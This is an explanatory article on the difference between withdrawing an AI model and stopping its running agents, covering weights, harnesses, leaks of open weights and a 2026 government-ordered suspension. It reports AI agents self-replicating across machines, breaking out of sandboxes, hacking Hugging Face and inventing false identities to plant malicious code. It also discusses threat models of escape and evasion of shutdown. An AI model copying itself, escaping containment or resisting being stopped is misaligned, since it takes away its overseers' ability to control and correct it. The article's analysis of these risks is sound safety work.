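# Withdrawing an AI model and stopping its running copies

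## Weights, running instances and agents

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is stored as a very large file of numbers. When someone runs the file on a suitable computer, other software can turn the model's output into actions such as editing code, sending messages or operating a web browser, sometimes for hours without a person watching. Programs that do this are called agents, and as they have spread, whether anyone can shut one off has become a practical question.

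"Shutting down the AI" can mean withdrawing a model or stopping an instance. Withdrawing a model (some writers say "revoking") makes it impossible for anyone to run it again. Stopping an instance ends one running process and keeps it from resuming. A government that wants to eliminate a dangerous model and an administrator who wants to remove one misbehaving program from a server need different things from different people. The administrator usually has a much easier job, but how much easier depends on what an agent consists of and who holds each part.

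### One agent, taken apart

Suppose a developer rents a machine with one graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that does most AI arithmetic) from a cloud company and sets up an agent on it to fix bugs in a software project. The agent uses Qwen3.6-27B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2026.

The model weights are a file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model further. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion of them, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, gives the size of the release as 55.6 gigabytes. He ran a 16.8-gigabyte compressed version on his own computer. This version stores each number less precisely. The program he used saved it in a folder in his home directory, where he could copy or delete it like any other file.

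A weights file on a disk does nothing until somebody performs inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. This requires inference software, and a common choice is the open-source program vLLM. It loads the weights into the GPU's memory, takes in text, calculates a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. A single command starts a running instance, which is one process performing inference on particular hardware with a copy of the weights. An instance also holds temporary working data, chiefly a cache of intermediate results that saves recalculation. *AgenTEE* (2026), a paper on protecting agents from tampering, treats this temporary data and the weights as separate assets. The cache is lost when the process ends, but the weights file stays on the disk.

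Running a model requires a minimum amount of hardware. vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3.6-27B*, a page of set-up instructions, lists a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory for a version that stores each number in one byte, and one with 24 gigabytes for a version that uses half a byte. The research group Palisade Research ran the model on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent at one to two dollars an hour, so thirty days of continuous use would cost the developer between $720 and $1,440. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Meta's larger Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are also public, needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $200,000 of hardware. Many people who can download those weights don't have the hardware to run them.

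So far the developer has a system that answers when prompted, but not an agent. An agent also needs a harness, the ordinary software that gives a model its instructions and carries out the actions it chooses. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) shows what a harness contributes by removing parts of it. Without a loop, in which the system reasons, acts and observes the result before its next step, it answers once and stops. Without an interface to tools, the model can't read or change anything outside its own window of text. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts all code and configuration other than the model as harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness more narrowly, as the layer between the model and its environment. This definition excludes the thing being worked on, such as the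 developer's code, though even here the boundary is not always sharp.

An agent is a model together with the harness, memory and credentials that let it act over many steps. The broad formula, which groups some of these parts together, is good enough for building agents. For shutting them down, it helps to count memory and credentials separately, because different people control these parts.

The developer in the example uses Qwen Code, an open-source harness that runs in a terminal. According to Qwen's documentation, by default it asks for approval before it edits a file or runs a command, and it sets no limit on the number of turns in a session. The developer can switch the approvals off, and an agent that works unattended overnight needs at least some of them off. An employer can override the developer's settings with a system-wide settings file, but options typed when the program starts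 override that file.

An agent carries over mostly text from one day to the next. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes memory files as persistent, often human-readable text that an agent loads into every new session. Qwen Code calls this file QWEN.md. It loads one from the developer's home directory every time, and another from the project folder only when it starts there. Qwen Code also extracts memories from conversations in the background unless the user turns this off. Anyone with access to the disk can read, edit or delete these notes.

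Credentials are the keys and tokens that let the agent into other people's systems. Here they would include an access token for the website that hosts the project's code. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes static credentials, which persist throughout an agent's sessions, from tokens that expire after a set time. Unlike everything else on the disk, both kinds work only while the website that issued them accepts them, so the website can cancel them without access to the developer's machine.

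The last two items on the list are the network connection and money. The cloud company provides the connection, and it provides the machine as long as somebody pays for it.

| Part | In the example | Where it sits | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen3.6-27B, 55.6 GB | Rented disk; download sites; the disks of everyone else who downloaded it | The developer or the cloud company, for this copy; each other holder, for theirs |
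| Inference software | vLLM | Rented disk; public download sites | The developer or the cloud company, for this copy |
| Hardware | One GPU | The cloud company's data centre | The cloud company |
| Harness | Qwen Code | Rented disk; public download sites | The developer or the cloud company, for this copy |
| Instructions and memory | QWEN.md and settings files | Home directory and project folder on the rented disk | The developer or the cloud company |
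| Credentials | Access token for the code website | Rented machine, with a matching record at the website | The website; the developer |
| Network | The machine's internet connection | The cloud company's network | The cloud company |
| Money | The developer's cloud account | The cloud company and the developer's bank | The developer, the bank or the cloud company |

Alibaba, which trained the model, has no special power over this agent. It can take down the copies it published on download sites, but that would not affect the file on the rented disk or the versions that other parties publish. Willison's compressed file came from Unsloth, for example, and vLLM lists another made by Nvidia.

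### What it takes to make a second one

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model's weights stay on its provider's machines, and users reach the model over the network. GPT-4 is a hosted model. OpenAI pays to store and run it, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can host it because the weights are closed. They also distinguish local hosting, which uses one's own hardware, from self-hosting, which includes both local hosting and the use of rented cloud machines. The developer in the example is self-hosting.

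A company can offer the same model both as downloadable weights and through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to the company's servers. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* announces the model's weights on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two websites where people publish and download models, and also offers the model through Alibaba's API. Alibaba's sample program quits with an error if it cannot find an API key, the secret string that identifies a customer. vLLM's sample program, for people who run the weights themselves, sets the key to "EMPTY" because the software requires a value there, although no company checks it.

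The developer can duplicate the agent on another machine with little work if the agent relies on a hosted model. OpenClaw, the maker of another popular harness, tells users who are changing machines to copy their settings, keys, conversation history, logins to messaging services, and workspace files such as memory and prompts, but no weights. Much of this can also be moved to a different harness. Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw* explains how to transfer an agent's persona, memory and instructions to a rival product, along with API keys if the user asks for them. Afterwards there are two agents but no new copies of the weights, which the provider still holds. Both agents depend on the provider continuing to serve the model to them.

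When an agent runs on an open-weight model, its duplicate can include everything. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counts a replica as complete when it has the model weights, the application code and the runtime environment. Air and colleagues use a similar list of prompts, weights and harness. In their tests, agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's hosted models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them a Qwen model to install instead. These agents set up a working agent on the other machine, but it ran on a different model.

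A user can switch between the two arrangements. Qwen's *Model Providers* gives the same type of configuration for a company's hosted API and for a server such as vLLM on the user's own machine, and Sebastian Raschka's *Using Local Coding Agents* treats the harness, the model and the inference server as separate choices that a user can combine. An agent can therefore change models while keeping its memory and name, and many agents can use the same model. For this reason, *AI Identity* (2026) keeps separate records for models and agents. It counts two deployments of the same weights as the same model even if they behave differently, and defines an agent as a configured deployment that may last only for a session or a task.

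### Withdrawing and stopping

Withdrawal covers every copy of a model's weights and all future use. Whoever holds the only copies can withdraw the model by deleting them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) states that once other people have copies, nobody can reliably stop them from running those copies or passing them on.

Stopping applies to a single process that is running now. Its definition has two parts, ending the process and keeping it ended, because the second is harder. If the developer only kills vLLM, the agent stops responding at once. It loses the cache and perhaps its place in the task, since Qwen Code saves recovery checkpoints only if the user has turned them on. But the weights, the harness and the memory files are still on the disk, so one command can start a new instance, and the harness will give it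 the old notes. Launching a new instance from a surviving copy of the weights is a restart. Wiping the rented disk makes a restart more work, because somebody must download 55.6 gigabytes again and the notes are gone unless there is a backup. Closing the cloud account also removes access to the GPU.

A provider can also stop an agent that uses a hosted model without stopping the instance. The harness runs on the customer's machine and the instance on the provider's, where one process may serve many customers. If the provider cancels a single API key, the agent using it can no longer call the model, but the process keeps running for everyone else.

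Either act can happen without the other:

| | This instance stops | This instance keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| **Model withdrawn** | OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o | A private model whose owner deletes every stored file while one server still has it loaded in memory |
| **Model not withdrawn** | The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Copies of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on users' machines |

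Casper and colleagues cite the GPT-4o update as a release that OpenAI could take back, which it did by returning users to an earlier version. This removed the update from service, but OpenAI could run it again if it kept the file. Suspending a model, as happened with Claude Fable 5, also leaves the weights with the provider. Fully withdrawing a hosted model would require deleting its weights, which outsiders cannot easily confirm.

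The private model in the upper right is the rarest case, and it is temporary. Deleting the weights file does not stop a process that has already loaded it, so the instance keeps running with the last copy of the weights in memory. The withdrawal is complete only when that process ends.

A popular open-weight model normally falls in the lower right. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone. Anyone running a copy can stop it at any time, but OpenAI can stop only the copies on machines it operates.

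## Five claims inside "no one can shut it off"

Two people could disagree about whether anyone can shut off gpt-oss-120b and both be right, if one is thinking of its developer and the other of its users. Much of the public argument about runaway AI is ambiguous in the same way. "It" may mean a model, one agent or every copy of an agent, and "no one can" may mean that the company that built it can't or that nobody on earth can.

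### What the speakers mean

Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, the group behind the tests in which agents installed a Qwen model on other machines. According to Futurism, he told the Guardian that the world is rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because such an AI could send out its own weights and copy itself to thousands of computers. Copying does not by itself keep a computer's owner from switching it off, so his reason supports only a narrower claim, that it would be hard to find all the copies and stop them before more appear.

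Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described this worry more cautiously. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate from simplified tests that small models may be months away from copying themselves between household devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. They call such a program "challenging to shut down" because "there's no centralized point to shut off", and expect the number of copies to take days to double. They don't say that shutting it down would be impossible, and they are referring to the whole collection of infected devices, not any one of them.

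Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, agrees on the condition that the program runs on many devices without depending on a central service. In that case, he says in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, "there may be no single place to shut it down". Anthropic's test did not meet this condition, since the model that directed the copying ran on a separate server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

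Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had gone further a month earlier. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, he suggested that within a year AI might hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet", a network of infected devices under one operator's control. "Persistent" means that such a network would last, or come back, after people tried to clear it out, which Ladish's sentence does not claim.

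The doubters also differ from one another. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security whom Futurism also quotes, thinks that the Palisade tests used unrealistically soft targets, and that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be far too conspicuous. He questions whether an agent could spread, but leaves open what anyone could do about one that already had. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post and thinks that running a small model on cheap televisions is no security crisis. Michael Bailey, who studies worms and botnets at Georgia Tech, expects self-replicating models to arrive, but in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* he calls Anthropic's use of the worm label "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because the researchers split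 models across several devices, which a worm does not do.

Other critics object to the word "rogue". In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), the journalist Glyn Moody counts it among the "unhelpful anthropomorphisms" that make good headlines but hide the real issues. He does not deny the danger, and he describes three incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. But his argument about the word doesn't show whether anyone can stop an agent.

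A law and ethics scholar makes a more substantial complaint in Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, which is that headlines about rogue agents give the false impression that the companies that made the agents could not control them. Ladish could agree, because he is describing a future system with copies all over the world, while the scholar is describing agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that hacked other organisations in 2026.

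### The claims and what follows from each

At least five claims are mixed together here.

| Claim | False if |
|---|---|
| 1. The model cannot be withdrawn. | The holders of the weights can between them delete every copy |
| 2. Its developer cannot stop the agent. | The company that trained the model can end the agent's process, or cut it off from the model, and keep it from resuming |
| 3. No one can stop this agent. | Anybody can: the user, the owner of the machine, the cloud company |
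| 4. No one can stop all running copies. | Somebody, or some group, can end every copy so that none is left running |
| 5. No one can prevent a restart. | Somebody, or some group, can keep everyone from launching a new instance |

"Developer" in claim 2 means the company that trained the model. For the bug-fixing agent in the first section, the developer is Alibaba and the user is the person who rented the machine and set up the agent. For the agents that broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was both the developer and the user.

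Claim 3 is the strongest possible claim about a single agent. If no one can stop the agent, then the company that trained its model can't, which is claim 2. Claim 4 also follows, because the agent is one of the running copies. Neither claim 2 nor claim 4 implies claim 3. Alibaba cannot stop the bug-fixing agent, but the cloud company can. And each copy of an agent might be stoppable by the owner of its machine, even though nobody has a list of the machines.

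The strength of claim 4 depends on what "no one" means. It may mean that no single party can stop every copy. That becomes true as soon as two people who answer to nobody in common each run one, and it is roughly what Zhou and Freeman, and Li, mean when they say there is no central point. Or it may mean that all the owners, cloud companies and governments in the world could not stop every copy together. If the number of copies is fixed, this implies that at least one is beyond everybody's reach, so claim 3 would be true of that copy. If the number is growing, every copy could be within someone's reach, and people could stop each one they found but never finish because new ones kept appearing.

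Claim 1 does not imply claim 3. OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, but users can still quit the program running it. The two claims are easy to confuse because "it" in "shut it off" can mean either the model or the agent. Claim 1 does not even imply claim 2. Alibaba can cut off an agent that uses Qwen3.6-27B through its API while the same weights stay on Hugging Face for everyone else.

Claim 1 implies claim 5 only if someone with suitable hardware wants to restart the model. A restart takes a copy of the weights, hardware that can run them, and someone to launch the process. An AI agent with a funded cloud account could also launch it. If a model cannot be withdrawn, the weights will be there, but the other two conditions may fail. Few people own the hardware for Llama 3.1 405B, and a model that no longer interests anyone may sit unused on download sites for years. The reverse holds without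 this condition. If no one can prevent a restart, no one can withdraw the model, because withdrawing it would leave no weights to restart from.

Claims 3 and 5 are independent. An administrator may be able to stop an agent but have no way to keep a stranger from starting another one. The reverse is also possible. If the last copy of a private model is in the memory of a machine that no one can reach, nobody can stop that copy, but nobody can restart the model once the machine breaks down.

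### Four hard cases

All of this assumes that people can tell whether the agent they are dealing with is the one that somebody stopped. This is often obvious, but not always.

Suppose a cloud company freezes the bug-fixing agent's machine and saves everything in its memory to disk, including the cache. The agent then does nothing, but the company can resume it days later from the word where it left off. Since stopping an instance includes keeping it from resuming, the company has only paused this one. To stop it, the company would also have to delete the saved memory or make sure that no one could load it. The pause still bears on claim 3, because anyone who can freeze an agent and then delete its saved memory can stop it. The pause doesn't withdraw Alibaba's model, which is as available as before.

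Now suppose the user ends the agent, deletes its notes, and restarts vLLM with the same weights but new instructions to answer customers' email. The model is running again, but the old agent is gone. In the terms of *AI Identity*, there has been one model and two agents. If the old agent caused trouble because of something in its notes or instructions, that cause is gone. But if the cause was in the weights, such as a readiness to take forbidden shortcuts that came from training, the email agent has it too.

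Claims 2, 3 and 4 don't apply to a copy that nobody is running, because there is no process to stop. Suppose a student downloads Qwen3.6-27B and finds that their laptop can't run it. Any withdrawal of the model is still incomplete while the file exists, because the student could buy a better computer or give the file to a friend who has one.

The most troublesome case is an agent that uses hosted models and whose character is stored in text files. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from Bau Lab, a research group that runs several such agents, describes how these files define an agent's behaviour. One of them, SOUL.md, sets out its personality, values and way of communicating. The files that distinguish one agent from another may total about 50 kilobytes, roughly a millionth of the size of the Qwen weights.

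If such an agent uses a model from OpenAI and OpenAI cancels its key, the owner can enter a key for one of Anthropic's models. The agent then reads SOUL.md and its notes and carries on under the same name. OpenAI has only stopped it from using OpenAI's models. Even if OpenAI also withdrew the model by deleting every copy of its weights, the agent would still be running.

By definition an agent includes a model, so strictly speaking replacing the model makes a new agent, which may behave differently or do the work worse. People who receive its messages would probably still see it as the same agent, since it has the same name, accounts and unfinished work. For anyone who wants to shut it down, the accounts and unfinished work matter more than which company's model it currently uses.

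In 2026, people who write about AI safety began to use the term "personality self-replicators" for agents of this sort that copy their files to another server and start a second agent there without copying any weights. Such an agent complicates the step from claim 5 to claim 1, which relied on a restart needing the weights of one particular model. If "restart" means bringing back the character, any sufficiently capable model will do, and no one can prevent it by withdrawing a single model. The providers could still prevent it by all refusing to run the agent, as long as only their hosted models are good enough to run it. Once an open-weight model is good enough, their refusal is no longer sufficient, and whether anyone can shut off the agent also depends on whether anyone can withdraw that model.

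### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

The same confusion affects reports of incidents. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Oliver Sourbut (2026) warns that without clearer terms people will talk past each other, overreacting to some events and underreacting to others. He separates breaking in and breaking out, which have both happened, from full escape, which he considers hypothetical but perhaps close. He also lists insider infiltration as hypothetical. His running example is the attack on Hugging Face, in which 700 of the 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another took part, according to the investigation Techdirt summarises.

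Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Criminals do it every day, and Sourbut, who puts the damage in the trillions of dollars a year, considers it large but mostly manageable. When an AI breaks in, the news is about which system it entered, not where it runs. A process on OpenAI's computers can break into Hugging Face while OpenAI remains able to end it. Breaking in therefore has no direct bearing on any of the five claims. It becomes relevant if the agent obtains something that could keep it running elsewhere, such as credentials for other machines.

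An agent breaks out when it gets past the limits of its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which a company or laboratory runs software it does not yet trust. This bears on claim 2 less than headlines suggest, because the process normally still runs on the machines of whoever started it, and they can end it once they know. They may not find out for a while, though. Techdirt describes a test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which an agent invented false identities and tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The institute's first sign of this was a security alert about the agent's network use. *…but have the weights left the server?*, a commentary on the Hugging Face attack, criticizes OpenAI for failing to notice its escaped agents for days. OpenAI could have stopped the agents during those days but did not, and from outside that is hard to tell apart from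 claim 2.

The same commentary demands that OpenAI demonstrate, after every such incident, that the model has not fully escaped and that no copy is running on someone else's computer, though its author thinks a copy unlikely. If a hosted model's weights did get out and someone or something ran them on an outside machine, claims 1 and 2 would become serious questions for that model for the first time. The developer would no longer hold the only copies (claim 1) and could no longer end the process by turning off its own servers (claim 2). An open-weight model has less to escape from, and what matters is who controls the machine that runs it.

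Full escape does not settle claims 3, 4 and 5. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has left its servers and is also acting to evade human control. A stolen model that ran on one rented machine and did nothing to hide would meet only the first condition, and the cloud company could stop it by closing the account. If it were evading control from many machines, stopping this agent and stopping all running copies would both be harder. Whether anyone could prevent a restart would still depend on who else had a copy of the weights and the hardware to run it.

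## Why public weights cannot be withdrawn

How far a developer can withdraw a model depends on who else has held its weights. Withdrawal is easiest when the weights have never left the provider's control. In June 2026, for example, a single letter from the US government led Anthropic to take its newest model offline for about eighteen days.

### The Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter,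 reports that Lutnick forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic went further than the order and cut off everyone, though neither the order nor the cutoff involved deleting anything. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening. The order took effect at once, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

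The cut-off took less than five hours. By 9:59 that evening, according to *Grounded*, in the newsletter AI Central, programs that called either model got an error message directing them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Other companies that sell Anthropic's models had to act too. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in every version of its coding assistant Copilot, including a cloud agent that works on a customer's code without needing the customer's own computer.

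Agents that were using Fable 5 lost it in the middle of their work. The Estonian news site AM.ee summarises Anthropic's notice to developers in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Existing Fable 5 sessions would end with an error, new ones would start on Opus 4.8 or the user's default model, and requests for Fable 5 from other companies' software would fail. Anthropic advised those companies to switch to another model. This helped only if the other model was good enough for the job, and Legion, an American start-up that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers, said that it was not. Legion sued the government on 23 June, and The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its complaint that it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously". As a plaintiff,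 Legion has reason to stress the damage, but nobody disputes that it lost access.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, and the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Lawyers still dispute whether export law gave him the power to issue the order. Controlling access was simple in practice because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) points out, a Fable user never sees the weights, so whoever controls the servers can admit everyone, only some users or no one.

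The government could not have shut off every model with the abilities that worried it. Its order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, several found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was defending its product. If it is right, though, Lutnick switched off only one of several models that could find these vulnerabilities. A letter to Moonshot would not have stopped people from running the copies of Kimi they already had on their own machines.

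### From a few licensees to a year in public

Some developers give the weights to selected customers under contract. The developer then knows who received the files and can require them to delete their copies, but it has to trust that they do so and that nobody made another copy first. In January 2024 a compressed version of a model by the French company Mistral appeared on the internet. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Despite Mistral's contract with the customer, the file stayed in circulation.

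After a leak, the developer no longer knows everyone who has the weights, and the newer holders have signed no agreement with it. If only a few people have the weights, there may still be time to stop the spread. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) writes that the authorities might be able to keep weights within a limited group, but that verifying nobody had copied them further would be extremely difficult.

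Meta's LLaMA went from restricted release to public sharing in about a week. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. In early March, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan to a copy on BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders send pieces of a file to one another without a central server. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites hosting copies or download tools, and GitHub removed a repository containing a script for fetching the weights. The notices worked on companies that faced legal risk, but no such company controlled BitTorrent, and people kept sharing the file there. Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that ran the smaller versions of LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

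Once a model's weights have been public for an hour, other people may already have copies. At one gigabit per second, a speed that many homes and every data centre can get, the 55.6 gigabytes of Qwen3.6-27B take about seven and a half minutes to download. The largest open models, at around a terabyte, take a little over two hours on the same line and about a quarter of an hour on one ten times as fast. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, explaining that they had missed the toxicity testing that the company required. By then other people had copies, which they posted on Hugging Face under their own accounts.

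OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and people have since compressed it, trained it further and posted the results under new names. Most of these versions can do most of what the original does, so anyone trying to withdraw the model would have to find them too. After a year, even a full list of the people who had downloaded the original would therefore be of limited use.

### The argument, premise by premise

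Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report on how to govern open-weight models, write that such models "come with no undo button". The argument for this has five premises:

1. A copy of the weights costs almost nothing to make.
2. A copy runs without contacting its maker.
3. Nobody keeps a register of everyone who has one.
4. One surviving copy is enough to make more.
5. Nobody can prove that no copy survives.

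The best-supported premise is that a copy of the weights costs little to keep. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one consumer disk, although training a frontier model may take 10,000 GPUs or more. Jamieson O'Reilly points out that a program secretly copying itself would stand out on a company's network if it transferred 100 gigabytes, but someone downloading a public model has no need to hide the transfer. The cost of running a very large model limits how many people use it, but not how many can keep a copy.

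A copy also runs without any involvement from its maker. The usual file formats for weights hold numbers and no program that could report back, and people routinely run models on machines with no internet connection. But many people lack the hardware and use open-weight models through a hosting company, which they depend on much as Legion depended on Anthropic. If that company cuts them off, they need another host.

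A developer can keep only a partial record of who has a model's weights. A download site can log who fetches a file, and the developer can make people sign in and accept terms first. Meta had a list of approved researchers in 2023. But a list like this leaves out anyone who got the weights from a friend, a BitTorrent link or somebody else's account.

A single remaining copy is enough to keep a model available, because a copy of a copy is identical to the original. The recipient can confirm this by comparing a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. But a copy on a forgotten disk does no harm while nobody runs it, so a government that wanted to reduce a model's use rather than end it could tolerate many such copies.

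Proving deletion is also a problem for models that were never made public. Developers train a frontier model with many copies of the weights on different chips, and they save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, during training. Barnett argues that even if a developer kept tamper-proof logs of all this, someone could extract the weights from the hardware, and the developer would be better placed to do so than any outsider. He calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. On this view, Anthropic could not prove to a foreign government that it had deleted Fable 5, even though only the company and its partners were ever meant to hold copies.

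Public models differ from private ones because their developers can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. A developer doesn't know where all those copies are and has no control over the ones it does know about. If Anthropic and its partners deleted every copy of Fable 5, a private model, it would be gone even if no one could confirm it. Proof matters more to governments, which would have to decide whether to trust a rival's assurance that a dangerous model no longer exists.

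The argument also has a gap, because a government could in principle withdraw a model without deleting the copies, by controlling every machine able to run them. Barnett considers this possibility and writes that, to contain a dangerous model, states would have to gather even small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and check what the chips were doing. A model that takes tens of thousands of GPUs to train may run on only a few, so states would have to control far more hardware than they would to limit training. If the model can run on a cluster that nobody monitors, he thinks it could become "effectively impossible" to prevent people from using it. Qwen3.6-27B already runs on a single graphics card.

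The claim that public weights cannot be withdrawn is therefore a practical judgement, and it becomes more reliable the longer a model has been public and the more popular it is. Many models on Hugging Face attract little interest, and if an owner removes one before anyone has downloaded it, the withdrawal is complete. If thousands of people want a model, removing it on the first day is probably too late.

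### What delisting and licence termination achieve

A developer that regrets a release can still remove the weights from its own pages and ask download sites to remove other people's copies. It may also be able to end the licence. These steps reduce the number of people who will get the weights, but they don't affect copies people already have.

Delisting mostly works by making a model inconvenient to get. In August 2024 Runway, a video-generation company, deleted its pages on Hugging Face, including the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page by name stopped working until someone pointed them to another address. Other users had already saved the files and uploaded them again, so anyone who looked could still find the model. People who did not look, or who distrusted a file from an unknown account, went without it. If every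 large site refuses to carry a model, people can still get it through BitTorrent and private exchange, where the speed depends on how many people are sharing the file.

Ending a licence mainly affects companies. The licences for Meta's later Llama models let Meta terminate the agreement with a user who breaks its terms, and that user must then stop using the model and delete it. A cloud company with customers and a reputation to protect will usually comply. This matters most for the largest models. Hardly anyone can run Llama 3.1 405B at home, so most of its users would lose access if lawful hosts dropped it. People running the smaller Qwen model on a laptop would be unaffected.

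Individuals and foreign governments have less to fear from breaking a licence. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes although the terms prohibited it, and conclude that technical access to the weights matters more than legal restrictions on them. Some developers have also given up the option of revoking permission. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright permission. Meta's takedown notices in 2023 relied on copyright, but it was unsettled whether copyright protects numbers that a computer produced through training.

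### Attempts to make released weights revocable

Developers would have less reason to worry about any of this if they could disable weights after publishing them. Three kinds of technique aim to provide this ability or something close to it.

One approach ties the weights to particular hardware. The developer encrypts the weights before distributing them, and they can only be decrypted on a chip with a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip proves its identity to the developer's server, receives the key, and decrypts the weights inside the protected area. To withdraw the model, the developer stops issuing keys. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell hardware with protected areas, mainly so that customers can process confidential data on rented machines.

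Hardware locks are vulnerable because the weights have to exist in readable form somewhere in order to run. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secrets from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors and also undermined Nvidia's equivalent protection. The attack requires physical access to the machine and equipment costing less than $1,000. A cloud company that guards its buildings can reduce that risk, but someone who has the machine at home already has the access, and a single success is enough to produce an ordinary file that anyone can copy. Hardware locks therefore suit weights that a developer shares with a few licensees. They also remove much of what makes a model open, since every user has to ask the developer for a key.

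An expiry date is a weaker version of the same idea. Weights contain no clock, so something else has to enforce the date. If the developer uses a key that must be renewed, the expiry is only as strong as the hardware that protects the key. If the developer puts a check in the inference software, it affects only people who use that software, and several free programs can run ordinary weights without such a check. A developer could also train a model to stop cooperating after a certain date, but the model learns the date from its input, which the user controls, and further training can change the behaviour.

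Resistance to modification aims to keep people from training away a model's safeguards or teaching it something dangerous, but it does not stop them from running the model. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined two early published defences. They found that small changes to the test conditions, in some cases only a different random starting point, could defeat protection that had seemed to last.

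A more promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered out texts related to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of such material, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood, and their other abilities did not suffer noticeably. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. They are also small by current standards, and the protection covers only one subject, which the developers chose beforehand. Filtering cannot address a danger discovered after release, which is when a developer would most want to withdraw a model.

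### Ageing

Some people argue that being unable to withdraw a public model matters little, because the model soon becomes obsolete. LLaMA has been free to anyone since 2023, but few people now have a reason to run it because newer open models are better at almost everything. Obsolescence also reduces some dangers. If an attacker has last year's model and the defenders have this year's, the defenders can find and repair the weaknesses that the old model would exploit.

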